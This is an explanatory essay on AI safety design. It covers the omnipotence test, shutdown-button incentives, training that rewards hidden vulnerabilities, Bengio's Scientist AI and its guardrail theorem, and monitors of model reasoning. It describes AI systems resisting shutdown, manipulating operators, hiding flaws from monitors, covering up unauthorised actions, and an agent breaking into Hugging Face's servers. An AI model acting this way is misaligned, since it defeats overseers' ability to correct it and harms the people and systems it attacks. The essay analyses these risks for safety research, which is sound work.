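Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* describes a way to check that expectation. Suppose an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be a disaster, the design has a bug, even if the AI will never have such power. If NASA's engineers found that an alignment of four planets would make their software blow up a rocket's engines, they would fix the software even if the next alignment were a century away.

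Nobody can run this test, but it still changes designs. Programmers might plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, which assumes they can react faster than any gain happens. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect any ability nobody has approved and pause itself. The test is also a reason to prefer a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones. If an AI acquires a thousand new options overnight, a list of forbidden plans will probably miss some of the dangerous ones, but no new option is on the permitted list until somebody approves it.

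One commenter on the page thought the test was too ambitious for an AI with many parts, because the whole system would have to stay safe even if only one part became omniscient. The commenter doubted that such large gaps would develop unnoticed. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit the stronger part or suspend itself. But the weaker part may have to notice the gap, and that would be difficult if the gap were large enough.

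### The shutdown button

Suppose developers add a button that suspends an AI to disk. The non-adversarial principle requires the AI to want the button to exist and to want to be suspended when somebody presses it. The AI must want the button to reflect the operators' decision, without wanting to influence that decision. It must also want only an orderly suspension to follow.

These requirements are hard to achieve together. An AI that is fetching coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't deliver the coffee after being switched off, and this reason keeps returning in new forms. To see how, suppose the AI picks whatever gives it the highest expected score, and there is a 20% chance that the operators will want to press the shutdown button before the coffee arrives.

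| What the AI scores points for | Expected score if it leaves the operators alone | What scores more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for delivering the coffee | 8 | Disabling the button: 10 |
| 10 for the coffee, plus 12 if a working button exists | 20 | Locking the operators out of the room with the button: 22 |
| 10 for the coffee, plus 12 if the operators get their way about pressing the button | 20 | Talking them out of wanting to press it: 22 |
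| 10 for the coffee, plus 10 for suspending itself after a press | 10 | Starting a second program to fetch the coffee, then provoking a press: 20 |

Each new clause removes one incentive and creates another. In the last row, a button press and a delivery are worth the same, so the AI would have no reason to influence the operators if it couldn't start a second program. But the values have to match exactly. If suspension earned 11 points, the AI would try to get itself switched off, and if it earned 9, the AI would try to avoid being switched off. Even at exactly 10, it would have no reason to repair a broken button.

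Developers could instead try to keep the AI from ever thinking about the button, but the button is part of the world, and a general search for accurate descriptions of the world will tend to find it. Useful searches therefore seem to include some that people don't want the AI to run. Arbital, which describes most of these incentives without the numbers, calls the implementation of its own principle a "major open problem".

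Today's language models don't add up points as they act, so nobody can attach clauses to them in this way. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that the incentive is still there. He points out that developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances, and then reward it for completing tasks and pleasing raters. After training, the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming, and staying in operation helps with almost any goal. A larger model trained for longer gets better at finding actions that work, so Bengio expects misbehaviour to grow more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

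### Training as a contest nobody intended

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* treats any strong search as dangerous, whether or not anyone means harm. Many AI researchers are unconvinced because they see no enemy in training. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to explain how conflict arises in training.

Developers rely on assumptions about what an AI will learn in training. They might assume, for example, that a system trained only to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans. If the assumption is true, they are safe however capable the system is. If it is false, a more capable system is more likely to discover what they missed, so a less capable one would be safer. Their safety then depends on the AI behaving as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it towards whatever is true.

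In one of the essay's examples, the biologist Michael Wade bred groups of insects for low numbers of adults. Some groups had fewer young, as one might expect, but in others the adults ate more eggs and larvae. Wade had selected for small populations, and the insects produced them in several of the many possible ways, without working against him.

The same thing could happen when people train a superintelligent programmer. They reward it for programs that run well and penalise every vulnerability they find. If it writes a program with a vulnerability they can't detect, they give it full marks. That rewards it for hiding vulnerabilities, even though neither side set out to deceive the other.

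A commenter objected that false assumptions can cause harm whether or not a system discovers them, as in a nuclear reactor, and that an AI might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The author replied that the assumptions in question are about the learner itself. That answers the first objection fairly well, since a more capable learner is more likely to make an assumption about what it can't learn false. It doesn't answer the second, because what the AI does with its discovery depends on what training has rewarded, and in the programming example the trainers have rewarded the wrong behavior.

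### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful AI that has no aims, so people would have none to oppose. This *Scientist AI* would generate theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to do research, check what AI agents propose to do, and work out how to build more intelligent AI safely. Bengio founded a nonprofit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop it. LawZero says that agency depends on intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. It wants to increase intelligence while restricting the other two.

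The design changes both parts of the training that Bengio blames for unwanted goals. It converts ordinary text into records of who said what, to stop the system from absorbing human aims. If somebody writes online that a mushroom is safe to eat, the record shows only that the person wrote this. The system has to explain why they did, and one possible explanation is that the mushroom is safe. A user can then ask whether the mushroom is safe and get an answer to that question, rather than an imitation of what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this conversion must achieve, but the researchers don't yet have a finished algorithm.

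The other change is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, as a simplified version of an example from the paper shows. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and people react to the published forecast in a way that makes the actual chance of a rise match any forecast between 25% and 75%. A predictor that preferred the number to be near 10 could forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever it was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would drift towards 10.

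Up and down are mirror images in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. It must give the same chance of a rise at −5 as of a fall at 5. The predictor that prefers 10 gives 75% for the first and 25% for the second, so it isn't consequence-invariant. A predictor that steered the number towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the property is difficult to test for from outside. They require the property of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly lack it.

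Their main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk beyond a set limit. Among untrained predictors that are equally far from honest answers, let *R* be the largest fraction that are dangerous. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply that fraction by. Then, at every stage of training,

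P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the safety case depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

They expect *C* to be small because training does not reward causing harm, and *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 healthy users, the predictor must wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

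Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration does, as do the seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's dialogue. If one misconception about vulnerable people caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be close to 1%. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

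Small permitted risks can also add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.01, the most the guardrail allows. If the increases add, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by nearly 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say anyone deploying the system must check for this accumulation separately. The theorem's measure of risk is also based on what an honest reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the theorem gives no protection against dangers the data don't reveal.

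As Hatfield-Dodds warned, a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, so a predictor may not remain just a predictor. LawZero plans to put any agency into separate code that people can audit. The proof doesn't cover the safety of the combined system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names such extensions as a direction of current research.

By late 2026 the project had more money and theory than working systems. It started with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources to train and test core parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block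 harmful actions. That would be useful, but putting a barrier around an agent that somebody else has trained is a form of opposition.

### Whether anyone can confirm what an AI wants

Moon and Varshney take the opposite approach and argue for containment verification. They argue that nobody can currently formally verify the properties that safe training aims for, so safety shouldn't depend on them. Training can at best support a claim about expected kinds of input, and an adversary can use other kinds. They also cite experiments in which models kept hidden bad behaviour through standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning didn't reflect how it had reached its answer.

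The two positions partly agree. Arbital wants barriers as well as good aims, and Moon and Varshney leave deception to methods such as training. They disagree about whether people should count on the barriers or the aims. For harms that a simple rule can block, such as an unauthorised payment, a barrier seems the better choice because people can check it. For an AI that gives advice, there may be no such rule, and then its aims matter whether or not anyone can verify them.

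Evidence from late 2026 suggests that developers can't yet confirm those aims. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions Claude took during tests and the company's own use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions didn't allow.

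*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, ought to be the most direct way to find out what goals an AI has. For years the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts that people could understand. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey, who works on the team, announced that it now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

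One reason for Anthropic's change is that an easier method, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, is getting less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a more capable model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

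Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Some translate that activity into text, and the company already uses such monitors on its products. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Better monitors would help more with catching bad aims than with confirming good ones. A monitor that detects a model planning to deceive its users gives developers definite evidence of a bad aim, but if it detects nothing, the model may be honest or its plans may take a form the monitor can't translate. Training a model until a monitor stops flagging problems is also risky because, as with the undetectable vulnerability, developers could reward the model for plans that the monitor misses.

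### AIs that other people build

A method for building AI that never becomes an adversary protects people only from the AIs of developers who use it. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of creating an adversary, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. If one developer cuts its chance to zero, the total falls only to 62%. If all 20 instead adopt a less effective method that halves each developer's chance, the total falls to 40%.

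Some people wouldn't adopt the non-adversarial principle. Bengio and colleagues expect that an operator might deliberately release a self-preserving AI for profit or to do harm, and note that some people would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity. For these people, an AI that searches for ways past everyone else's defences is working as intended, so the principle gives them no reason to change it.

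An honest predictor could also help attackers. If someone asked it which of ten attacks on a power grid was most likely to succeed, it would give an accurate estimate. The guardrail should withhold that answer, but anyone with their own copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say their safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

Everyone else has to protect systems against AIs whose design they can't influence. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested the agent that broke into its servers, and had only its own defences to stop it.
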